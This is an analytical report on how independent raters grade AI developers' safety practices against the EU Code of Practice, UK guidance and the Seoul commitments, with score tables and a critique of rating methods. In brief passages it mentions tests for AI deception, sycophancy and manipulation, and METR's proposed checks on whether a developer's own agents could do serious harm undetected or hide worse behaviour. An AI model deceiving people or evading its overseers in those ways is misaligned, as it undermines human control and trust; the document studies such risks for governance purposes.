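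The vagueness Bitkom complained about results partly from what companies had asked for. When drafters replace a fixed requirement with words like "appropriate" or "indicative", providers gain freedom but become less certain about what the AI Office will accept. Microsoft had asked for both flexibility and legal clarity.

The chairs gave several reasons why the burden was reasonable. They expected the safety rules to cover only a few models and providers. The final text lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways, and no provider has to repeat an assessment that still fits its model's risks. Samwald and colleagues also recognise that a company may find a more efficient method that is at least as safe. These points address complaints about cost better than complaints about vagueness, because a provider still has to convince the AI Office that its alternative works.

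Microsoft signed anyway, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Mandatory external evaluation and the manipulation risk evidently did not stop it. As with Google, the signature alone doesn't show whether concessions elsewhere persuaded it to sign.

Copyright was a separate dispute, over another chapter of the Code. Microsoft wanted changes to the rules on how website owners can reserve their rights against AI training. Börsenverein (2025), the German book trade association, complained that the third draft settled open legal questions in ways that disadvantaged authors. These clauses have little to do with how well a company manages severe risks.

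### Did the requests cause the changes?

The final text moved towards Microsoft's position on six of nine points. The points differ in importance, so this doesn't mean Microsoft got two-thirds of what it wanted. Making external evaluation optional would have changed who checks the most dangerous models, whereas making qualifications indicative changes little for a company that already employs experienced researchers.

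Not every match was equally close. On early model assessments, the chairs deleted the measure Microsoft wanted removed and moved parts of it where the company had suggested. That match is specific enough to be notable, but the chairs already wanted to merge commitments. They had announced further streamlining a month earlier, and had listed streamlining among their main aims for the third draft before Microsoft asked for more of it.

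The best evidence that companies caused a change to the text concerns the previous round. In their notes on the third draft, Oliver and colleagues wrote that providers in particular had objected to the paperwork around adequacy and adherence assessments. They said they had removed one assessment, of whether a company was following its own framework, "to address these concerns". As the drafters, they had little reason to exaggerate companies' influence, so their account is strong evidence that providers as a group changed the clause, though not that any one company did.

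The chairs later reversed part of that concession. The final text again requires providers to assess whether they are following their framework, at least once a year after releasing a model, and to record any instances where they did not.

The final text has no notes like those on the third draft, so there is no comparable account of the last round. It is also unclear whether the chairs read Microsoft's April paper, which the company sent to a national ministry after the deadline for written comments. German officials may have passed on its arguments through the AI Board, and Microsoft may have made the same points in the developers' workshops in March.

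Microsoft also sent papers after the one in April. *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (Lobbyregister, 2025), an entry in the German lobby register, shows that the company sent the economics ministry an eight-page paper on 6 June and another on 23 June, while the chairs were finishing the text. A tally based on Microsoft's June requests, or on those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, could look different.

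The minutes of the March workshops and the written comments on the third draft might at least show whether anyone other than developers objected to the language clause.

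## What does a score against government guidance measure?

A score against government guidance measures how closely a company's documents match a list of practices. The score rises when the company adopts more of the practices, but also when it describes itself better, or when drafters shorten the list or make its wording vaguer. Such scores can still be informative, because even some leading companies show no public sign of meeting certain requirements of the EU Code.

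### The 2023 review

Within days of the UK government publishing Emerging Processes, a team led by Cambridge researchers graded six companies against it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 practices under the paper's nine headings and looked for each in the safety policies the companies had published on the same day as the paper.

Fifteen people scored the companies, including specialists in AI alignment, regulation, forecasting and the security of language models. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met, and none for each it didn't meet, so the highest possible total was 84. At least two people assigned or checked each score. The team then turned percentages into grades, with a minimum of 90 percent for an A, 80 for a B, 70 for a C, 60 for a D and 50 for an E. Anything lower was an F.

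| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

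In October 2023, only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling, and Microsoft referred to the one OpenAI was still writing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since published safety frameworks. The table therefore no longer shows how the companies compare, but it is still a good example of what this kind of scoring can and can't do.

Small differences in the table mean little. One point is worth 1.2 percentage points, so the gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI is about the difference between a "maybe" and a "met" on one practice. Anthropic would have dropped to a C if the scorers had changed one practice from "met" to "failed". The team called its work a rapid review, asked for criticism, and put its spreadsheet online so that readers could try different scores.

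The middle mark also allows companies with very different records to get the same score. A company whose documents leave it unclear whether it meets each of the 42 practices gets 50 percent, and so does a company that clearly meets 21 and clearly fails the other 21.

The 42 practices also overlap, so a company can lose many points for one decision. Meta lost most of its points on security and misuse, which the reviewers connected to its policy of releasing models openly. The UK paper acknowledged that a developer that releases models openly gives up many of the usual ways to prevent misuse. Meta's F therefore partly reflects one strategic choice that lowered its score on several practices.

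### Did the scores reflect what companies did?

The scorers read what companies had written and did not check whether it was true, so a company that promised something and never did it would have received full marks. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users. It may have had controls on its other training data that it didn't describe. Amazon's policy was short and left out subjects that others covered.

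Anthropic's mistake also suggests that companies, which saw the paper before it came out, wrote their policies as answers to the government's headings. A high score may therefore partly show that a company was good at answering the questions it was given.

The review's examples fit what is known about where the paper's content came from. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues named two practices that no company met:

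- letting outsiders assess the data that goes into a model, and sharing information from data audits
- preparing for the worst cases of misuse, including by quickly rolling back or withdrawing a model

Both fall under headings that the UK government itself added. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which falls under a heading they had already accepted at the White House in July 2023.

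We would expect this if companies score well on their own earlier promises and worse on what officials added. But three examples are too few to establish that pattern, and there is a counterexample. None of the companies did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, even though that also came under a heading they had accepted.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described the 42 practices as ones that companies "should be following", but the UK government had told each company to judge which practices applied to it. Google DeepMind's score of 75 percent therefore doesn't mean that it ignored a quarter of what the government had asked it to do.

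### How does deleting a requirement change a score?

Suppose a guidance document has 40 requirements and Company X meets 30 of them. Its score is 75 percent, a C on the 2023 scale. Lobbyists then persuade the drafters to remove five of the ten requirements that X fails. X now meets 30 of 35, or 86 percent, and gets a B without changing anything it does.

The deletion also affects X's competitors. Company Y met 34 of the original 40 requirements, including the five that the drafters removed.

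| | Original text (40 requirements) | Shortened text (35 requirements) |
|---|---|---|
| Company X | 30 met: 75%, C | 30 met: 86%, B |
| Company Y | 34 met: 85%, B | 29 met: 83%, B |

Y still does everything it did before, but its score has fallen and X now scores higher. If the drafters had removed seven of the requirements that X fails, X would have met 30 of the remaining 33 and earned an A.

Softening a requirement can raise a company's score more than deleting it. If the drafters reword the five requirements so that X passes them, X meets 35 out of 40, or 87.5 percent.

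Merging requirements changes scores too, but not always in companies' favour. The third draft of the EU Code had 16 safety commitments and the final text has 10. If a rater gives one point per commitment, a company that fails one loses about 6 percent of the available points under the draft and 10 percent under the final text.

A rater can detect these effects by scoring each company against both versions of the guidance. If X still gets 75 percent against the original text, its score improved only because the drafters changed the text.

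The new score of 86 percent is fairer if the five deleted requirements called for tests that don't work, because X was then right to ignore them. If the tests were useful, the old score of 75 percent is fairer. The arithmetic doesn't show which is the case, so a rater needs to know why the drafters made the change, and this is why evidence about industry influence matters for interpreting a score.

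### What do full marks and vague wording hide?

The ceiling problem already affected parts of the 2023 review. The reviewers called OpenAI's safety research excellent and Amazon's policy short and less detailed than others. Both companies still got two points for conducting safety research, because both met that practice and the scale gave no extra credit for doing it much better.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought that all six companies passing might mean the practice was "written too broadly or vaguely", and recommended tightening it. They could also have concluded that all six really did useful research. Either way, the item raised every company's score by more than two percentage points without distinguishing between them.

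Several vague requirements together can raise a company's grade. Suppose 10 of 40 requirements are so vague that every company meets them, and one company meets 12 of the other 30, which are more demanding. It scores 40 percent on the demanding requirements, an F, but it meets 22 of the full 40, which is 55 percent, an E. A reader who sees only the total would overestimate how well the company did on the demanding requirements.

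Vague wording also makes it harder to give a zero. If a text asks for "appropriate" safeguards, a scorer who finds some safeguards can hardly fail the company, and may settle for "maybe", which is worth half marks on the 2023 scale. A company could therefore score 50 percent without clearly meeting any part of the guidance.

The reviewers hoped that comparing companies would encourage a "race to the top". But the comparison gives a company with full marks no further reason to improve, even if its safeguards are still too weak for the models it builds.

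### Does the guidance only record existing practice?

If drafters write down what leading companies already do, those companies will score well from the start. This was partly true of the UK paper. For the EU Code, the best evidence is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), a comparison by Stelling, Yang and colleagues that the University of Oxford hosts.

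They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. These documents included safety frameworks and model cards (the reports that developers publish about a model). For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They warned that their comparison did not assess legal compliance.

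The result makes it harder to argue that the draft's measures were unrealistic, since for most of them, several companies had already described something similar. But it doesn't show that companies already complied with the draft. Suppose a code has 10 measures, and 5 out of 12 companies follow each one. Every measure then has five precedents, but the average company follows only about four of the ten, and it's possible that no company follows more than five.

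A precedent can also be weaker than the measure it supports. For example, a company may say it sometimes hires outside testers, while the measure calls for outside testing of every new model unless a valid exception applies. The company may also have later dropped a promise or never kept it.

Most measures could have precedents even though CSET judged that the final chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Each measure may exist somewhere in the industry without any company following all of them.

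Human uplift trials show how quickly a precedent can lapse. In these trials, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and that an outside laboratory ran one on models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found no reported trial for any of the nine newer flagship models it assessed, including Anthropic's and Google's.

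### How does the Future of Life Institute use the EU Code?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. It is the clearest current example of a rater using the EU Code, because in its evidence sheets it prints passages from the Code next to a description of what each company does.

The previous edition came out on 2 December 2025 and covered eight companies, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). One of its sheets quoted the Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities, such as giving it tools or testing a version trained not to refuse requests. The Future of Life Institute found descriptions of such methods from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and wrote "Not Mentioned" for the other five companies.

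The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. By then Meta and xAI had also described such methods, although xAI said only that it tested versions without safeguards. The Institute has added passages from laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The Future of Life Institute told its seven expert reviewers to use their own judgment when grading companies. It told them that the comparison with the Code and the state laws was background and set no grading thresholds, so the Code doesn't determine the grades. The reviewers graded companies in six areas, with no fixed weights for the 37 indicators. The overall score is an average of the six area scores, on the American scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

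| Company | Overall grade | EU Code | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Declined | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | No public stance | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | No public stance | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Signed the safety chapter only | Yes |
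| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No public stance | No |
| Mistral AI | F (0.33) | Signed | No |

OpenAI's grade comes from the Institute's tables and matches the one in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), although one sentence in the Index gives OpenAI a C+.

Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to its other results. Anthropic and Mistral AI both signed, but Anthropic came first and Mistral AI came last. Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Awarding a point for signing would give Mistral AI the same credit as Anthropic and more than Meta.

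The Institute does use signatures on the EU Code and the Seoul commitments as two of its indicators. It also reports that four companies without a safety framework gained some credit in that area for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Companies therefore get some credit for signing government texts even from a rater that doesn't use those texts as its marking scheme.

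The reviewers can mark a company down for something the Code doesn't require, which avoids the ceiling problem. But readers can't check the result as easily as in 2023. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the passages from the Code influenced them.

The Future of Life Institute's evidence also depends on what companies choose to reveal. In 2025 xAI told the Institute in a survey that outsiders had tested Grok 4 before release, and that one of them had access for more than five weeks. In 2026 xAI didn't return the survey, and the Institute's new sheet has no details of outside testing for Grok 4.1. xAI may have stopped the testing or only stopped reporting it.

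### Do companies already meet the minimum?

The ceiling problem affects a requirement only once companies meet it. Until then, a rater who copies the requirement can still separate companies that follow it from those that don't. This is a good reason to keep scoring companies against the EU Code, but it applies much more to some requirements than to others.

| Requirement | Public evidence up to June 2026 | Does it still separate companies? |
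|---|---|---|
| Test for harmful manipulation (EU Code) | Anthropic and Google DeepMind report tests; xAI reports only related tests; the other six report none | Yes, including the leaders |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities (EU Code) | Anthropic describes a procedure; OpenAI says it has no written requirement; others have partial commitments, none, or duties under Chinese law | Yes, including the leaders |
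| Have outsiders test the model before release (EU Code) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta name testers; the other five don't | Yes, but not the top four |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Seven of the nine companies signed; five have published one | Yes, but not the top four |
| Set measurable risk thresholds (EU Code) | Most published thresholds are descriptions, with few numbers | Depends on what "measurable" means |

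**Manipulation.** Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could run campaigns to suppress votes or polarise a country. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants to measure whether its model could change their beliefs. The Institute found no manipulation tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, although OpenAI signed the Code. xAI tested for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

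This is close to a real version of the deletion example. If the chairs had granted Microsoft's request to take manipulation off the mandatory list, a rater who took its criteria from the Code would have had no reason to mark OpenAI down for the missing tests, and OpenAI would have scored higher without running any more tests.

**Incident reporting.** The Code gives providers 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. Surprisingly, OpenAI said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. The AI Act already requires such reports, so OpenAI may have meant only that it had no policy of its own beyond the law. It does publish regular reports on people who misuse its models. Anthropic has a written procedure that covers who assembles the response team and how the company meets legal deadlines.

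**External testing.** The Code still exposes a gap on external testing, but only between the top four companies and the rest. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no such testing, which is firmer evidence than the silence of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral AI. A rater who simply asks whether outsiders tested the model would give the top four the same mark, despite large differences between them:

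- For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic names one outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, which examined cyber capabilities and alignment.
- For GPT-5.5, OpenAI names several, covering biology, cybersecurity and deception. It had already put the model into broad use inside the company before they finished.
- Meta says that outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before broad internal use.

A more detailed reading of the Code would separate these companies further, because the Code also covers evaluators' access, time and resources. But its exceptions make compliance with those details harder for an outsider to judge. For example, Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 less capable than its earlier Claude Mythos Preview, so it might be able to use the exception for similarly safe models, and the public might never see its justification.

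Z.ai and Mistral AI clearly fell short of their Seoul commitment to publish a framework. A rater can't conclude that they also fell short of the EU Code, because a provider can send its framework to the AI Office without publishing it. Similarly, a company that doesn't mention manipulation tests in public may still have described them to the Office.

Even the leading companies may be failing the Code's requirement for "clear and measurable" thresholds. The Institute reports that thresholds are rarely quantitative, which leaves it unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's thresholds are all qualitative. Meta uses benchmark scores for cyber risks but discloses no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks. A strict rater could fail most of these companies, while a lenient one could accept any description precise enough to test.

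The Seoul promise to stop work on a model that a company can't make safe enough is a similar case. The Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, so a rater could mark these companies down without going beyond it. But a rater who checks only whether a signatory has published and implemented a framework would miss the change. The Institute's Seoul indicator lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as published and "substantially implemented". For Anthropic, this rests on the company's own survey response.

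A gap also means different things for different companies. A signatory that doesn't test for manipulation may be breaking a commitment. Meta and the three Chinese companies never agreed to follow the Code, so the same gap shows only that they fall short of a standard they didn't accept. For Mistral AI, the meaning depends on whether any of its models counts as having systemic risk, since the safety chapter applies only to those models.

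A rater who took every criterion from the EU Code would already have to leave three other weaknesses out of the score. The Institute looked for independent experts who had checked a company's own safety evaluations and how the company interpreted them, and found none at any of the nine companies. The only rule it printed beside this indicator was an Illinois law that requires yearly audits from 2028, with no matching passage from the Code. The Code mentions uplift trials only as one example of an evaluation method, so a company can skip them and still comply. The Institute also graded companies on their plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, which it says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. No company scored above a D+.

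## Should independent raters ask for more than governments did?

Raters have good reasons to ask for more than governments did, but they should grade companies on the extra demands separately. The grade against government guidance then shows whether a company did what officials asked or what it promised, and the second grade reflects the rater's judgement of whether that is enough. If a rater combines the two, a company that broke a promise can dismiss its low grade as a difference of opinion.

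### Why keep to the guidance?

Government guidance has a public authority that an unelected rater's own criteria lack. The EU Code, for instance, spells out duties set by a law that elected representatives passed. Companies have also accepted some of these texts. Mistral AI promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so it can't easily call that expectation unreasonable, the way it could with a rater's own criteria.

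Outsiders can check scores more easily when they are based on government guidance. Readers of *AI Safety Policies*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's 2023 review, can dispute any mark in its spreadsheet because the government text behind each one is public.

Guidance also limits how much raters' own politics can affect their grades. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) treated companies' growing ties to the military as a developing risk. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that this was the panel's view of the companies' policies, not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. Someone who wants democratic armies to have the best AI might have graded the same companies higher. A rater who kept to the nine headings of the UK paper would not have had to take a side, because none of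 those headings covers military work.

Grading companies against government guidance doesn't remove every dispute of this kind. Mistral AI told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. Meta had also lost points, partly for releasing models openly, in a 2023 review that used the government's criteria. But those reviewers could reply that officials had chosen the criteria.

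Raters still have to use judgement when they apply guidance. They decide which text to use and whether a safeguard is "appropriate".

### Can a company change the standard by itself?

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, which it can't do alone with the Seoul commitments or the EU Code. This is a strong argument for grading companies against government guidance rather than against their own policies. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of that argument.

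GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and sections on regular risk reports and external review.

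A rater who checked only whether Anthropic followed its current policy would have had no pause requirement to check once the company deleted it. The Seoul text still requires a company to stop if it can't keep a model's risk below its threshold, whatever its competitors do, so a rater using that text could mark Anthropic down for the deletion.

Two things weaken this result. First, Anthropic sets the threshold. If it defined an intolerable risk as a large addition to the risk from other companies, it might never have to stop while they continued. This idea was already in version 2.2, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if it would add little to the risk from a competitor without equivalent ones. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

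Second, the Seoul commitments allow a company's approach to "evolve" if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic (2026) did this in a post explaining the new version. A rater could give the same revision full credit for transparency and no credit for the promise to stop. It would be a stretch to read permission to change an approach as permission to drop the commitment itself, though a lenient rater might excuse the dropped promise because the company disclosed it.

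Fixed criteria can reveal such changes even if no government wrote them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored xAI on criteria from SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management. xAI's scores fell when it replaced a commitment to external testing of its safeguards with a statement of what it "may" do. Companies can lobby governments to change guidance, as they did with the EU Code, but they have no formal role in revising a rater's criteria.

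### Why ask for more?

People who read a safety rating usually want to know how dangerous a company's conduct is. Measuring compliance with government guidance may not tell them, because the drafters also had to consider costs, legal limits and whether companies would sign. If the guidance omits an important safeguard for one of those reasons, a rating based on it is still accurate about compliance but can mislead people about risk.

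A developer that scored eight out of eight on the Seoul commitments could also advertise that it "fully meets international safety standards". The statement would be defensible even if the developer had no outside checks and had set its thresholds very high, and few customers would read paragraph VIII to see what the commitments require.

Guidance also goes out of date. The UK paper came out in October 2023. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, which Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson wrote for the UK AI Security Institute, summarises newer thinking from companies, governments and researchers. A rater who kept strictly to the 2023 paper would ignore what the government's own specialists had learned since.

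The chairs of the EU Code expected it to become outdated too, and called for a review about every two years. The first would be due around July 2027, so it need not have begun by October 2026. Developers release new flagship models several times a year, so several generations could come out before the Code addresses a new kind of risk.

Raters could, for example, move sooner than governments on risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its own agents could do serious harm undetected, and whether training might hide evidence of worse behaviour. These questions are based on how a disaster could happen, rather than on what a company has agreed to do, as a guidance checklist is.

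### Do the texts cover what OpenAI has proposed?

In September 2026 OpenAI itself proposed safety cases before training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. None of the three government texts requires one before training begins:

- **Emerging Processes** recommends a risk assessment before development. That is the closest match, but an assessment can list dangers without arguing that they are acceptable, and the paper is voluntary.
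- **The Seoul commitments** cover risks across a model's life, but companies assess them before and during training only "as appropriate".
- **The EU Code** requires a provider to decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office around the time of release. The early assessment in the third draft would have come closer, but the chairs removed it.

A rater who graded only against these texts could not give a developer credit for making a safety case before training, or mark OpenAI down for failing to do what it had proposed. Such a failure would not break a commitment, because proposing a rule for the whole industry is different from promising to follow it alone. But OpenAI's proposal makes it harder to dismiss the criterion as an outsider's invention.

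### A rubric that starts from the risk

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, designed a way to grade company frameworks without copying a list of required practices. It has seven criteria, which they divide into three categories:

| Category | Criteria | What a grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility, robustness | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
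| Adherence | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Will the company follow it? |
| Assurance | Transparency, external scrutiny | Can outsiders verify either of these? |

Graders mark each criterion from A to F, using 21 more specific indicators. To assess credibility, for example, they look for a clear causal path from the company's measures to lower risk, evidence for each step, and agreement among experts. A company that sets a threshold for biological weapons would have to explain why its tests would detect a model that crossed it.

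This largely avoids the ceiling problem. Alaga and colleagues write that credibility doesn't depend on existing best practice, and that the ideal framework might rule out training frontier models until developers can formally verify their safety. A company could follow every current recommendation and still get a low grade.

The rubric's categories roughly correspond to the three outcomes of the Seoul commitments, but graders judge success differently. The Seoul text requires a company to explain its thresholds, while graders using the rubric also assess whether the explanation is convincing.

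The drawback is that graders may disagree. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that few people have the expertise to apply them, and that neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart. They suggest surveying experts, ideally more than 20, or letting them discuss and revise their first grades. Auditors with access to confidential information could go further, but only if the company cooperated. The rubric remains a proposal, with sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks but none for real companies.

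Alaga and colleagues leave the criteria unweighted and advise against a single overall grade. A company with an F for both effectiveness criteria and an A for everything else would look good on average, although its framework wouldn't work. They suggest that graders who want a total could multiply the three category scores. If a company scored 0.2 for effectiveness and 1 for the other two categories, its scores would average 0.73 but multiply to 0.2.

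Their sample formula also multiplies each category by a weight, but the weights would multiply every company's total by the same constant and so would not change the ranking. Graders who wanted effectiveness to count for more could square that score instead.

### What did SaferAI find?

SaferAI's rubric is much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth 25 percent:

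1. **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, including unknown ones, and how they could cause harm.
2. **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and which measurable signs would trigger action.
3. **Risk treatment:** its safeguards, and how it checks that they work.
4. **Risk governance:** who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits the process.

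A company scores 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it and 100 percent if the company meets it to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than statements of what a company "may" do. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The team published its reasons for every score, more than 100,000 words in total.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve | Best score on every criterion |
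|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 54% |
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 20% | 75% |

The first version of the study gave a range of 8 to 35 percent and estimated that a company adopting every best practice already in use would reach 52 percent. The revised version gives 8 to 34 percent and 54 percent, which is consistent with the table, where the four area ceilings average just under 54. The revised figures describe frameworks from 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has issued four newer versions since, most recently on 26 May 2026.

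A rater might want to go beyond existing practice because a company could copy the best passage on every subject from its competitors and still score only 54 percent. For example, no company put a number on the total risk it would accept, and none committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

But the low scores don't prove that the companies are unsafe. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and score only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with good unpublished procedures can score badly. Weak promises can also score well, because a company gets credit for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. So although SaferAI asks for more than governments do, it is no better able than the 2023 reviewers were to tell whether a promise is well designed or kept.

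### Are the weights arbitrary?

SaferAI's decision to weight its four areas equally is a judgement, and it affects which company comes first. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about 19 percent of the total, with the other three areas sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. If governance didn't count at all, G42 would drop from third to fifth. The bottom three companies, Magic, Naver and Cohere, would be the same either way, so the broad groups are more reliable than the exact order.

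Weights can also hide an important change. SaferAI's criterion for pausing development when safeguards are inadequate is worth about 3 percent of the total. Anthropic scored 50 percent on it under the old policy, so cutting that to zero because of version 3.0 would lower the company's overall score by less than two percentage points. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute made reversing the change one of its main recommendations to Anthropic.

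Rankings differ between raters too. Meta scored one point above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment, but well below it in the Future of Life Institute's index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at frameworks, where Meta made more explicit commitments, while other raters also counted research and reports on individual models. Both results can be right, but a company can quote whichever is more favorable.

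Raters who use government guidance still have to choose weights. Giving each of the 42 UK practices two points treats a plan for withdrawing a dangerous model as no more important than doing some safety research. Raters can at least publish their weights and show which results change under reasonable alternatives.

### Are the raters independent?

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 earned some of its highest marks for features that readers can verify in the text, such as a management risk committee and annual external audits. Even so, a company that gets advice from its rater has an advantage in knowing what the rater wants to see.

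Other raters and researchers have different ties. METR evaluates models in partnership with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so companies may suspect that it grades them on whether they share its views. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, also led an early investment round in Anthropic, which came first in the index, though none of this shows that anyone changed a grade.

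Some of these organisations also contributed to the guidance. The UK government thanked both the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Alaga and colleagues worked, for their help with Emerging Processes. A rater that keeps to government guidance may therefore still be using a standard it helped shape. Raters could reduce this concern by disclosing their funding and any past advice to companies, and by having someone else score the companies they have advised.

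### Do standards from other industries fit AI?

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have decades of data on failures, so they can estimate how often a valve sticks or an engine stops and use those figures to decide whether a design is safe enough. AI developers have no comparable record for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. SaferAI's example of a risk tolerance is a less than 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. A company could publish a limit like this without having a reliable way to tell whether it was meeting it.

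The objection is weaker for governance. Banks and other firms have long had internal auditors and board risk committees, and an AI company could set them up without solving a scientific problem. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may be failing to adopt mature governance practices, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

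A rater should therefore interpret the two kinds of zero differently. A company that scores zero for lacking an auditor could fix that this year, but a zero for lacking a risk estimate may reflect the state of the science. It still matters to the public that nobody can say how large the risk is.

### What can raters learn from car safety?

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them stars, shows that a rater can ask for more than the law does and change an industry. It published its first results in February 1997, with backing from governments and motoring organisations. Carmakers objected that the criteria were so severe that no car could ever earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but the Volvo S40 did so in July 1997. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five.

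For many years Euro NCAP ran its main frontal test at 64 kilometres per hour, compared with 56 in the European legal test. Crash energy rises with the square of the speed, so Euro NCAP's test involved about 31 percent more energy. A car could be legal and still get a poor rating, and buyers could see the difference.

Euro NCAP has also kept raising its requirements. The Fiat Punto received five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling much the same car. An AI company's rating would fall similarly if the rater raised its requirements and the company did not improve its safeguards.

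The comparison with car crash tests supports asking for more, but crash tests have advantages that document grading lacks. Testers measure the forces on a dummy, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Testers can also buy a car without the maker's permission, whereas outsiders can't normally examine a model before release or the agents a developer uses internally.

Researchers can also check the stars against real accidents. In 2002 Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer in two-car collisions than cars with two stars or no rating. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, which are too rare to compare across companies. Raters could test their scores against smaller events, such as security breaches or safeguard failures, if companies reported them consistently. Until they do, it remains an assumption that a company with a better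 framework is safer.

The carmakers' first objection is still a useful warning that companies may call a criterion impossible when they haven't tried to meet it. Volvo could prove the carmakers wrong with a car, but an AI developer that claims to meet a strict criterion may have only another document as evidence.

### How could a rater combine both approaches?

A rater could give each company separate marks for compliance and adequacy. The first would cover only what the company had promised or the law required, and the second would cover whether its safeguards seemed good enough for the models it builds, regardless of the guidance.

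Suppose a rater uses ten criteria from government guidance and ten of its own. One company meets nine of the guidance criteria and two of the rater's, while another meets six and five. Both score 55 percent overall. Separate scores would show that the first company mostly keeps its promises but does little more, while the second breaks more promises but has more of the additional safeguards. An investor worried about fines and a citizen worried about disasters might reasonably prefer different companies.

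| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance only, as in the 2023 review | Readers can trace each mark to a government text | The rater can't recognise anything better than the guidance |
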